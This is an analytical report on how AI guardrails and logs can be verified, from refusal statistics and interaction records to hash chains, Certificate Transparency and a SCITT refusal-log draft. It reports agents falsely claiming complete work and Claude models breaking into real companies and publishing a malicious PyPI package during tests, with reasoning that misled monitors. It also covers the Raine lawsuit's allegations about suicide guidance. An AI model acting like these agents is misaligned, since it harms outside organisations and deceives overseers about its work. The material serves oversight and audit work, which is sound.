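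Models' reports of finished work are also unreliable. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review collections of files and say how they had scoped the review. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent never saw any distinctive content from at least one file. In its final report, the agent falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, did not mention the gap in 213 and disclosed it in 152. Leaving out the gap is less serious than making a false claim, but the user had asked how the review was scoped.

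The absence of an action from an agent's report is even weaker evidence that the agent didn't take it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' reports with logs from 5,115 sessions and found that the reports mentioned only 9.4% of the actions. This is not necessarily dishonest, because a useful summary has to leave out most steps. But a report that doesn't mention opening the finance director's mailbox gives almost no assurance that the agent didn't open it.

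An admission of failure deserves more trust than a claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents. The records contradicted nine of the agents' reports, all of them claims of completion, and none of the 21 admissions of partial completion or failure. With only 21 cases, up to one in seven such admissions could still be false by the rule of three. Even so, an investigator with limited time should check reports of success first.

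### When refusals are good evidence

A model's refusals across a well-chosen set of requests are still evidence of how it tends to respond. Models treat most requests fairly consistently. Gondil found almost no requests that a model refused about half the time. In *The Instability of Safety*, a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority of 20 replies about 92% of the time. Chance differences between runs also partly cancel out over a large set of requests, so the overall refusal rate can be steady even when individual decisions vary.

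The choice of requests matters most. Someone other than the developer should draw them from a stated source, such as a service's recent traffic, and the developer should not have trained the system on them. The set should include permitted requests and reflect the languages and conversation lengths that the service handles. If persistent users are a concern, testers should repeat and reword each request and record whether any attempt succeeds.

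Testers should then examine the whole reply and every tool call, and have people check a sample of the grading. Their report should give the number of requests of each kind and show which refusals came from a filter. It should also identify the model version, filter and system prompt. In *Mind the GAP*, changing only the system prompt moved the share of GPT-5.2's runs without a forbidden tool call from 16% to 73%.

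A count of refusals becomes informative once a test has measured how often the model refuses forbidden and permitted requests. Suppose an outside laboratory finds that a bank's assistant refuses 98% of forbidden requests and 2% of permitted ones. Last month the assistant handled 255,000 requests and refused 9,900. If last month's users resembled those in the test, the bank can estimate that the assistant refused 4,900 of about 5,000 forbidden requests and wrongly refused 5,000 of about 250,000 permitted ones. That leaves about 100 forbidden requests that the assistant answered, which the bank could identify only by reading the conversations.

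## What can records of real interactions show?

The bank needs a record of each interaction to find the forbidden requests that its assistant answered. An interaction record is a stored account of the input, the output and what the system did in between. Unlike test results, these records come from the service's real users, attackers and long conversations. But they contain a lot of private information, and many companies delete them or never keep them.

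### What a record must contain

TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, a guide for corporate security chiefs, recommends logging who or what started each action, the model version and guardrail settings, the inputs and outputs, the tools and data the model used, and any human intervention. A reviewer checking a guardrail also needs each guardrail's result, even when it flagged nothing.

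| Part of the record | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Input, including images and files | What the user asked for |
| Context, such as the system prompt, earlier messages, saved memories and retrieved documents | What else the model had in front of it |
| Full output, including anything a filter held back | What the model wrote and what the user saw |
| Tool calls and their results | What the system did |
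| Versions of the model, filters, settings and policy | Which rules and controls applied at the time |
| Each guardrail's verdict, with its score and threshold | Whether the guardrail ran and what it found |
| The system's response to each verdict | Whether a flag had any effect |
| Human steps | Who approved, overrode or reviewed something, and when |

A transcript can show that an assistant helped a user plan a fraud without showing why the filter didn't prevent it. The filter may have been switched off, scored the request as harmless, or given it a high score just below the threshold. Or it may have flagged the request correctly, and the rest of the system failed to act on the flag. Each fault needs a different repair. Running the filter again on the saved text gives only partial evidence of which fault occurred, because the company may have changed the filter since, and a new result can't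 show that the filter ran during the original conversation.

### Raine v. OpenAI

A lawsuit over a teenager's death shows how much can depend on these missing parts. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents found the conversations when they searched his devices, and they sued OpenAI that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, from the family's law firm, Edelson PC, sets out their allegations, which OpenAI disputes.

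According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and uploaded image for signs of self-harm. It flagged 377 messages, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores facts about a user, had recorded his age. The family alleges that OpenAI's systems still never stopped a conversation. They also allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help him write a note.

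If the figures are right, they suggest two separate faults. The classifier was highly confident about 23 messages, yet the conversation continued. It also gave a score of 0% to the last photograph he uploaded, which showed his preparations. A better classifier might have caught the photograph, but would have made no difference to the 23 messages the existing one had already caught.

The complaint presents the scores as OpenAI's own records from the time, but the passage that reports them does not explain how the lawyers obtained them. It attributes the 0% score to the Moderation API, which OpenAI also offers to outside developers, so anyone with the saved chats could have run them through it later. Scores produced that way would show what the classifier could detect, but not whether it ran during the conversations or whether anyone at OpenAI received a warning. If OpenAI kept internal logs,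 they could show whether either happened.

A flag on a distressed user's message also doesn't mean that ChatGPT's reply broke a rule. Whether it did depends on what the reply said and which rules applied that day. The family's complaint alleges that in February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told ChatGPT to "take extra care in risky situations" instead. If so, a reviewer would have to judge a reply from January and an identical one from March by different standards.

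In its November 2025 response to the lawsuit, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, and that his full chat history showed his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It also said he had told the chatbot that he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes OpenAI's further defence that his own "misuse" of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm. OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal and says the family cited only selected excerpts, The Decoder reports.

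Both sides' counts could be accurate. ChatGPT could have recommended help 100 times and still given dangerous information in the same conversations, and the plaintiffs acknowledge in their complaint that some replies included crisis resources. The full transcripts would show where each appeared, but the public can't read them. Even a complete record can't show what he would have done without ChatGPT, so establishing cause requires other evidence.

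In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists Raine among the cases. In the latest reported step, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the Raine family's allegations.

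### Claude's break-ins during tests

In the Raine case, the two sides draw different conclusions from the same conversations. In 2026, Anthropic drew one conclusion from a set of transcripts in July and a different one from the same set in September.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and within a day found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. When it published the report, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in. Without stored transcripts, the incidents might never have been discovered.

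Anthropic's first search also missed an incident. In August, while gathering transcripts for the independent evaluator METR, the company found a set it had left out of that search, which contained a fourth incident from January.

All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models reasoned about this in different ways:

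- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, in four separate runs. It recognised that the company was real but carried on, in some runs because it assumed the company was part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 outside systems ran it. The model had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks said 2026.
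- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its intended target and tried eight times to quit the task, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. When it could not, it broke into a third party's machine.

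In July, Anthropic judged that the first three incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic largely accepted that they believed it. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

It had changed its conclusion after running experiments on the saved transcripts. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the run, one at a time, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79% as real. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

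The researchers also restarted the run from saved points after editing the evidence. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to write that its target might be real, but didn't significantly change what it did. An explicit statement that it had reached a live public host stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time when that was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

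Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, favouring interpretations that let them continue, and had been reckless in pursuing the task. It found no attempts by the models to hide their actions, and no evidence that Mythos 5 was knowingly dishonest in its reasoning. The evidence for bias is good because it comes from comparing the same model's responses under different conditions. The exact percentages are less certain, since AI graders classified most of the answers and another model simulated some of the tool results. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* says METR would investigate for an initial eight weeks, with access to employees and a wider set of transcripts. METR appears not to have published its findings by early December.

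TechTarget's list of things to log includes the model's reasoning, described as "how the model made its decision". The Mythos 5 case shows that a log can't reliably supply this, because the reasoning a model writes may be a poor guide to why it acted. When Anthropic tested new automated monitors that read a model's reasoning, they caught the other two incidents in the main analysis but missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. The tool calls are firmer evidence, because they show that the model uploaded the package, whatever it believed.

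A reviewer also needs to know what the model could see at each moment. During the 1,881-action Mythos 5 run, software twice condensed the earlier part of the session to save space. Researchers paused the transcript at different points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. The share of answers in which it acknowledged that it might be rose from near zero to about 40% after the second condensation. A full history of the session would not by itself explain that increase.

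Outsiders can do this kind of work only if a company gives them access. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says that OpenAI gave outside investigators about 1,300 agent transcripts from July 2026, including the models' raw reasoning. Investigators also have to check whether records are genuine. In METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

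### Estimating how often guardrails fail

A company may also want to know how often its guardrails fail across all its traffic. Millions of conversations are too many for people to read, so the company runs a detector over them, usually another AI model, and counts the conversations it flags. The share flagged can differ from the true violation rate because the detector misses some violations and flags some harmless conversations.

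The correction uses two properties of the detector. Its sensitivity is the share of real violations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it leaves alone. If the true violation rate is r, correct flags make up r × sensitivity of all conversations, and false alarms make up (1 − r) × (1 − specificity). The flagged rate is the sum of the two, and solving for r gives:

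true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, where doctors face the same problem with imperfect tests for rare diseases.

Suppose a detector has 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, and it flags 0.2% of conversations. The formula gives an estimated violation rate of 0.001 / 0.799, or about 0.125%. In a million conversations, the detector would raise 2,000 flags, about half of them false alarms, and miss about 250 violations. If the specificity were 99.8% instead, false alarms would account for all 2,000 flags, and the estimated violation rate would be zero.

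A difference of a tenth of a percentage point in specificity therefore determines whether the estimate is about 1,250 violations or none. Sensitivity matters much less here. Lowering it from 80% to 60% would raise the estimate only from 0.125% to 0.167%.

Measuring specificity this precisely takes a lot of work. If reviewers check 10,000 harmless conversations and the detector flagged 10 of them, their best estimate of specificity is 99.9%. But sampling error in that estimate alone leaves a 95% range of roughly 0.02% to 0.19% for the violation rate.

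Reviewers can reduce the problem by reading the flagged conversations and discarding the false alarms, but this doesn't catch violations that were never flagged. In the example, about one unflagged conversation in 4,000 is a violation, so a reviewer who read 1,000 of them would probably find none. By the rule of three, finding none would only show that the violation rate among unflagged conversations was below 0.3%, which allows for almost 3,000 missed violations in a million conversations.

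OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That was 1.2 million of the roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI warned that because such conversations are rare, small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly. That warning is justified, since a detector with 99.95% specificity would flag 0.05% of messages even if none of them concerned suicide.

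These figures count users in distress, not guardrail failures. Measuring a failure rate requires someone to judge ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI reported that an update had reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80% across several mental health categories, but a percentage reduction doesn't show how many remain.

Rarity also makes claims about accuracy hard to interpret. According to the Raine complaint, OpenAI's documentation lists its moderation tool's accuracy at detecting self-harm as up to 99.8%. If only 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, a tool that never flagged anything would classify 99.95% of messages correctly.

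Even the corrected formula is of little use for the rarest events. After discovering the fourth break-in, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its own tests, training and related work. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 70 million. A detector with 99.9999% specificity would still raise about 480 false alarms in a collection that size, so every flag would need further review.

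The search result is reassuring, but four known incidents are a small test of the search method. A method that finds only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16.

### What the records miss

Records reveal most harms only after they have happened. PyPI removed Claude's malicious package within about an hour, but outside systems had already run it. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in, even though it already had the transcript. How quickly a company can respond depends on how often someone checks the records. Anthropic now also uses monitors that can block an action as it happens, and reports that these monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in these incidents in tests.

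Some harms do not show up in chat records. A user may follow a chatbot's wrong advice about a medicine, fall ill and never return to the conversation. A criminal can split a request between two companies' chatbots so that each company's record looks innocent. In these cases the first sign of trouble comes from a hospital, a victim or the police, and nobody knows which record to check until then. A company that wants to learn from its records therefore needs a good way for people to report harm.

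Other records don't exist by the time somebody needs them. Providers delete conversations after a set period, users delete their own, and some business customers have "zero data retention" contracts, under which the provider agrees not to keep their conversations. Some laws set minimum periods for keeping logs, but they don't cover every system. A missing record is not evidence that the guardrail worked or that it failed.

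### Privacy and the New York Times case

A company could avoid this problem by keeping everything, but it would then be storing what people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. This conflict reached court in the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI. The newspaper wanted evidence of how ChatGPT reproduced its journalism. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had deleted. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy commitments to users. Its general duty to keep new logs ended that September.

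In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI had argued that 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. This objection is reasonable on privacy grounds but statistically weak. An expert estimating how often ChatGPT reproduces articles also needs the conversations in which it didn't, and the remaining 0.01% would still be 2,000 conversations.

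A random sample with names removed exposes far fewer people than a complete archive and is good enough to estimate a rate. But it doesn't remove the privacy risk, because a person's job, town and illness may together identify them. It also doesn't help someone whose own conversation isn't in the sample.

Companies can also study conversations without having staff read them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built for this. Claude summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software then groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a description of each group. The system drops groups with too few users or conversations, and analysts see only the descriptions of the rest. In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

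This approach can reveal a new kind of misuse that no existing filter was designed to detect, such as many accounts producing similar spam. It is much less suited to finding rare harms, because the rule that protects privacy by dropping small groups also hides anything that happened to only a few people. A family also can't use group descriptions to find out what a chatbot wrote to their son.

Another option is to check conversations as they happen and not keep them. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, reports on a system for business customers that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. This monitoring can catch an attack in progress, but once a conversation is gone, nobody can check whether the monitor classified it correctly.

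A company could also keep different parts of the record for different periods. It might store guardrail verdicts and version numbers for several years, but delete the text after a few weeks unless someone has complained or a filter has flagged something serious. This would protect most users, and the company could still show years later whether a filter ran. But it would disadvantage people who complain late about a conversation that the filter wrongly passed, because the company would still have the mistaken verdict but not the text that could prove it wrong.

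## Can outsiders trust that a log is complete and unaltered?

A stored verdict can show years later that a filter ran, but only if nobody has tampered with it. The company under examination usually writes the log, holds the only copy and decides which parts to hand over. It could edit an embarrassing entry, delete it, or never record the exchange. A tamper-evident log lets outsiders detect later changes or deletions, and the cryptography for this is well established. It is much harder to check that a log is complete, meaning that it includes every interaction.

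### Hash chains

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short, fixed-length string called a hash, which serves as a fingerprint. Changing one comma in the data produces a completely different hash, and for a good hash function, nobody knows how to find two pieces of data with the same hash.

In a hash chain, every log entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Suppose entry 500 records that a filter passed a request, and somebody later changes "passed" to "blocked". The hash of entry 500 no longer matches the copy stored in entry 501, and anyone who recomputes the hashes in order will find the mismatch. To hide the edit, the person who made it has to put the new hash into entry 501, which changes the hash of 501, so every later entry has to be updated too.

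A company that controls the log can change an entry and recompute all the hashes after it, because a computer can recompute a million hashes in seconds. Signing the entries doesn't prevent this, since the company has the key and can sign the new version too. The company can also delete entries from the end. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening genetic designs made by AI agents, points out that the first part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so checking the chain won't reveal that later entries are missing.

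The remedy is for someone outside the company to hold the latest hash and the number of entries. If a regulator receives both every midnight and the company rewrites Tuesday's entries on Friday, the new chain won't produce the hash the regulator received on Tuesday night. The regulator can check this without storing any conversations. The company could still alter an entry before the next midnight, so sending the hash and count more often is safer.

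### Merkle trees

To check one entry in a chain, a user must work through every entry after it to reach the latest hash. A Merkle tree makes this much faster. For a log with eight entries, the operator first hashes each entry. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four new hashes, and repeats this to get two and finally one. This final hash, called the root hash, depends on every entry in the log.

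To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the hash covering entries 1 and 2, and the hash covering entries 5 to 8. The user hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of these in turn, and compares the final result with the root hash. If they match, entry 3 is in the log and unaltered. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs about 20. A similar proof can show that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order, with new ones added only at the end.

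The operator signs the root hash, and outsiders check everything against this signed summary. But a dishonest operator could keep two versions of the log, one with an embarrassing entry and one without, and give different people different summaries. Each person's proofs would still succeed against the summary they were given. *Gyokuro* (2026) calls this a split-view attack and notes that users and outside monitors have to compare what they received to detect it. A summary that only the company holds therefore gives outsiders little assurance, and copies held by several independent parties give more assurance than a single copy.

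### How the web does it

Web browsers already rely on logs of this kind. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed file that ties the site's name to its encryption key. Hundreds of organisations called certificate authorities can issue certificates, and a careless or hacked one could give a criminal a valid certificate for the bank.

Certificate Transparency is a system for making such mistakes visible. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a preliminary version to public logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp that commits it to adding the certificate to its Merkle tree within a set time, usually 24 hours. The authority attaches these timestamps to the final certificate, and Chrome and Safari require at least two. Anyone can run a monitor that reads the logs, checks that nothing has disappeared, and alerts website owners to certificates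 they didn't request. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) cites the case of Symantec, a certificate authority whose improper certificates were found in the logs.

Logs help only if people read them and act on what they find. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that the certificate authority Fina CA issued twelve certificates without permission for one of Cloudflare's internet addresses. The first dated from February 2024, but Cloudflare learned of the problem only around the start of September 2025. Cloudflare had no evidence that anyone had exploited the certificates.

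A log's operator can also sign a timestamp promising to add a certificate and then never add it. A browser could catch this by requesting proof of inclusion from the log, but none of the browsers Treitz examined does so, partly because the requests would reveal which sites the user visits. For users who have opted in, Chrome instead sends timestamps for a random sample of certificates to a monitor run by Google, which checks whether the certificates are in the logs.

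Treitz built a formal model of the system to test whether it always identifies who is to blame for a false certificate. The ordinary system does so only if the log is honest. Chrome's extra check can remove the need for that assumption, but having users compare signed summaries cannot. The comparison exposes a log that has two versions, but it misses a certificate absent from every version, because its absence creates no difference between them.

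The system works largely because browsers enforce it by rejecting certificates without timestamps, which makes those certificates useless to a criminal whose victim uses such a browser. An AI system's reply, however, is just as useful if nobody logs it. An AI company could attach a signed receipt to each reply, and a careful business customer could reject replies without one. But a man who asks a chatbot to undress a colleague in a photograph has no reason to insist on a receipt, and the colleague can't insist on one because they aren't party to the exchange.

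### A proposal for logging refusals

*Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes a log of this kind for AI systems, prompted by the flood of Grok images in January 2026. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is one person's work and has no formal status as a standard. Version 03 appeared in August 2026 and version 04 on 24 October.

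The draft builds on SCITT, a general design for transparent logs that the IETF published in June 2026 as RFC 9943. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues describe the design in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*. An organisation signs a statement and sends it to a "transparency service", which verifies the signature, adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a receipt. They designed it with software suppliers in mind, who might register a list of a program's components, but it can also be used for other statements. They warn that registration proves only that the organisation made the statement, which may be false, and that the organisation may register some statements and withhold others.

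Under Kamimura's scheme, an AI system logs an ATTEMPT when it receives a request, before any safety check begins. It must then log exactly one outcome for that ATTEMPT: DENY if it refused, GENERATE if it produced the content, or ERROR if something broke. An auditor can check that every ATTEMPT has one outcome and that the totals agree:

ATTEMPT = DENY + GENERATE + ERROR

The system logs an ATTEMPT before the guardrail's result is known, so if the guardrail fails and the company leaves out the GENERATE entry, the auditor will see an ATTEMPT with no outcome.

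Suppose the log for one day contains 1,000 attempts, of which 940 led to generated content, 50 to refusals and 10 to errors. These outcomes add up to the number of attempts, and they would still add up if the system had also generated 30 images through a route that doesn't write to the log.

| | Requests | Generated | Refused | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the log | 1,000 | 940 | 50 | 10 |
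| In reality | 1,030 | 970 | 50 | 10 |

The logged figures still balance because the 30 requests are missing from both sides of the equation. But leaving them out can make the guardrail look much more effective than it was. If the 50 refused requests were the only forbidden ones in the log, the system appears to have refused every forbidden request, but if the 30 unlogged requests were also forbidden, it refused only 50 out of 80.

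Kamimura acknowledges in the draft that a system which bypasses logging entirely "cannot be detected by this mechanism alone". In version 03, Kamimura wrote that creating the ATTEMPT first "prevents" a company from logging only safe requests. In the more cautious version 04, from October, Kamimura says only that this makes such behaviour detectable among the attempts that the company registered.

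The company could also register all 1,030 attempts and later delete 30 of them together with their outcomes, and the sum would balance again. A transparency service would reveal the deletion because its log is append-only. It would not help if the company recorded DENY for a request it had answered. The scheme shows that the company claimed to have refused and when it did so, but somebody still has to compare the claim with what the user received.

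### Why better signatures can't fill the gap

Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that cryptographically protecting a company's own log entries cannot establish that the log is complete. Two companies could have identical logs of 1,000 requests even though one handled only those requests and the other handled 30 more. An auditor who sees only the logs must reach the same conclusion about both, so a verdict that the logs are complete would be wrong for one of them. Signatures, hash chains and summaries held by outsiders would all be in order at both companies, so the auditor also needs a record that the company didn't write.

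An experiment with AI agents shows the same problem in working software. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, studied the records kept by an agent's harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools. They added a hash chain to one harness and made the harness keep false records in 28 runs, leaving out the model's reply in 14 and adding an invented sentence in the other 14. The hash chain passed its check every time, because it protects false entries just as it protects true ones.

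Logs can also omit events without anyone intending to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, rejects a reply that contains several tool calls and prompts the model to try again. It logs neither the rejected reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs of the unmodified program, 19 logs lacked tool calls that the model had made, yet each looked complete.

Careful reading often fails to reveal that a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues changed one detail in each of 115 records and asked AI models and people to identify the altered copies. One of the best models flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

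### Comparing the log with independent records

As a solution, Dai and colleagues tested a second record, kept outside the harness, of every message to and from the model and every process the agent started. Comparing it with the harness's own record exposed all 28 falsehoods. In a stricter test, they fixed the rules of comparison in advance and used 84 new runs with a different company's model. The comparison found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations. It raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records, although it found real omissions by SWE-agent in 15 of them. Each task took at most seven minutes, so the figures may not hold for agents that work for days.

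The outside record could also be false if the same company controls both it and the log. Dai and colleagues therefore obtained the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls in these runs, and every one matched exactly. This check works for a bank that runs an agent on another company's model, because the bank can't alter the provider's copies. It works less well when the provider is under examination, but the provider's business customers can then supply the independent record by logging their own requests and the replies.

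Auditors can also check the log against records kept for other reasons, such as invoices. If customers' invoices cover 1,030 requests and the log has only 1,000, 30 requests are unaccounted for. Auditors should get the invoices from customers, because the provider controls the billing system as well as the log. Free services have no invoices, so an auditor might measure network traffic instead. But traffic is usually encrypted and one connection can carry many requests, so a few missing entries would be hard to detect.

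Zhao recommends checking that every action in the independent record has an entry in the log and that every log entry has a real action behind it. Comparing only totals would miss a company that left out 30 real requests and invented 30 harmless ones. In an example Zhao constructed, an agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments to outside addresses, but the company's mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person using the same account may have sent the email. The mismatch shows where to investigate but doesn't prove that the agent broke a rule.

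Where the second record is made also matters. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues had a harness change a failed software test to a pass before reporting the result to the model, so the record of messages also contained the false result. The separate record of processes still showed the failure in all 11 runs where the test had failed. For an agent that makes payments, the bank statement would serve as the separate record.

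### Secret test requests

An auditor without an independent record can create one by sending test requests from ordinary-looking accounts. The auditor can later ask the company to prove that each request is in the log. The company must hand over its signed summary for the period before it learns which requests were tests. Otherwise it could add any that were missing.

If the company omits a random share f of all requests from the log, the chance that at least one of k test requests is missing is 1 − (1 − f)<sup>k</sup>, by the same reasoning as in the rule of three. If the company omits 1% of requests, 300 tests have a 95% chance of revealing it. In the earlier example, where 30 of 1,030 requests went unlogged, about 100 tests would give the same chance.

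In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues use nearly the same calculation to check whether a storage company still has a customer's file. If the company has damaged 1% of the file's 10,000 blocks, checking 460 random blocks will find at least one damaged block more than 99% of the time.

The number of tests needed depends on the share of conversations omitted and hardly at all on the size of the log, so the method takes little effort even for a large service. But a small share of a large log can still be many conversations. If a service has 100 million conversations a day, about a million a day could be missing even after a clean result from 300 tests.

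A company with something to hide probably wouldn't omit requests at random. If it leaves out only the conversations in which its guardrail failed, 300 harmless test requests will all appear in the log, and the 95% figure won't apply. To detect the omissions, the auditor would have to send forbidden requests and get at least one past the guardrail. If the guardrail misses 2% of them, 150 such requests have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure, which the auditor could then find missing from the log. If the guardrail misses only one in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000 forbidden requests for the same chance, and it would be difficult to send that many without attracting attention.

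The company might also log selectively in other ways, such as recording everything from accounts it suspects belong to auditors but not from others, or using an unlogged route only in one app or country. Test requests therefore have to resemble real ones in content, account history and payment method, and cover every way into the system.

Ateniese and colleagues acknowledge that random checks can't reliably find damage to a few blocks. They propose storing redundant data with the file so that the owner can reconstruct whatever the checks miss. Redundancy doesn't help with an incomplete log, because nobody can reconstruct an unrecorded conversation from other people's conversations.

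### The privacy cost

A log that outsiders can examine could expose what people ask chatbots. Kamimura's draft tries to avoid this by requiring the system to store a hash of each prompt instead of the prompt itself. Nobody can turn a hash back into text, but anyone with access to the log can hash a guess and search for a match. An insurer could try "What are the early symptoms of Parkinson's disease?" This works best on short, common prompts, because long, unusual ones are almost impossible to guess.

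The log can reveal more when its entries include optional details. Times show when a person is active, and a session number links one person's requests. If the log includes a pseudonym for each user, one correct guess about who a user is could link all of that user's entries to them. Kamimura recommends limits on who can search the log, how often they can search it and how long entries are kept.

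Another common defence is to add a long random number to each prompt before hashing it. An outsider can't test a guess without the number, but a user who keeps it can later prove that a particular prompt matches an entry. Kamimura's draft does not include this among its remedies for guessing.

Storing only hashes also makes the log less useful as evidence. An auditor can confirm that the system refused 50 requests but can't judge whether it should have. A woman who finds a fake picture of herself online could hash it and look for a match in the log, but resizing or recompressing the picture would change its hash completely. The draft also makes the output's hash optional, so there might be nothing to match.

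The company could keep the full text privately and let an auditor see selected conversations under strict conditions. The auditor could then use the hash to check whether the text matches what the company originally logged. This protects most users better than a searchable archive, but it requires the company to keep the sensitive text that the draft was designed to leave out.

### Who uses these logs

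As of early December 2026, no AI provider appears to have adopted refusal logs of this kind. In the October draft, Kamimura reports no known implementations outside VeritasChain, the organisation behind the proposal. VeritasChain has published a proof of concept but hasn't checked it against the draft. No court, regulator or auditor has accepted a package of these records as evidence.

Dai and colleagues examined 16 frameworks for running AI agents and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework itself. Three keep an append-only log, but the framework writes it. Newer research systems protect logs better against changes but still do not ensure that the logs are complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which deposits evidence of an agent's log on a blockchain, lists completeness as a non-goal.

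Companies that run agents on someone else's model can keep an outside record themselves, without waiting for providers to act. The one in Dai and colleagues' experiments took about 230 lines of code, plus 15 to 26 lines for each format of agent record. The code must run on a system that the agent can't alter, and an outside auditor can rely on the record only if someone other than the company holds a copy.

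## Can it be proved that a guardrail ran on a particular response?

A company can write "filter passed" in a tamper-evident log without running the filter. Two technologies offer evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the company. Special hardware can sign a statement about which program it ran, and a cryptographic proof can show that a computer did a calculation correctly. Both can link a particular response to a particular program, but they can't show that the program made the right decision.

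### Trusted hardware and signed statements

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an isolated area of a computer where a program can run without any other software, even the operating system, reading or changing what is inside. Phones use enclaves to protect fingerprints and encryption keys, and cloud companies rent them to customers with confidential data.

An enclave can also produce an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about exactly which program ran. This takes four steps:

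1. As the program loads, the hardware computes a hash of its code, which engineers call the measurement.
2. The program receives an input and produces a reply. It hashes the two together and passes this second hash to the hardware.
3. The hardware puts the measurement and the second hash into one document and signs it with a key that the program's owner can't extract. A certificate from the chip maker or cloud provider shows that the key is genuine.
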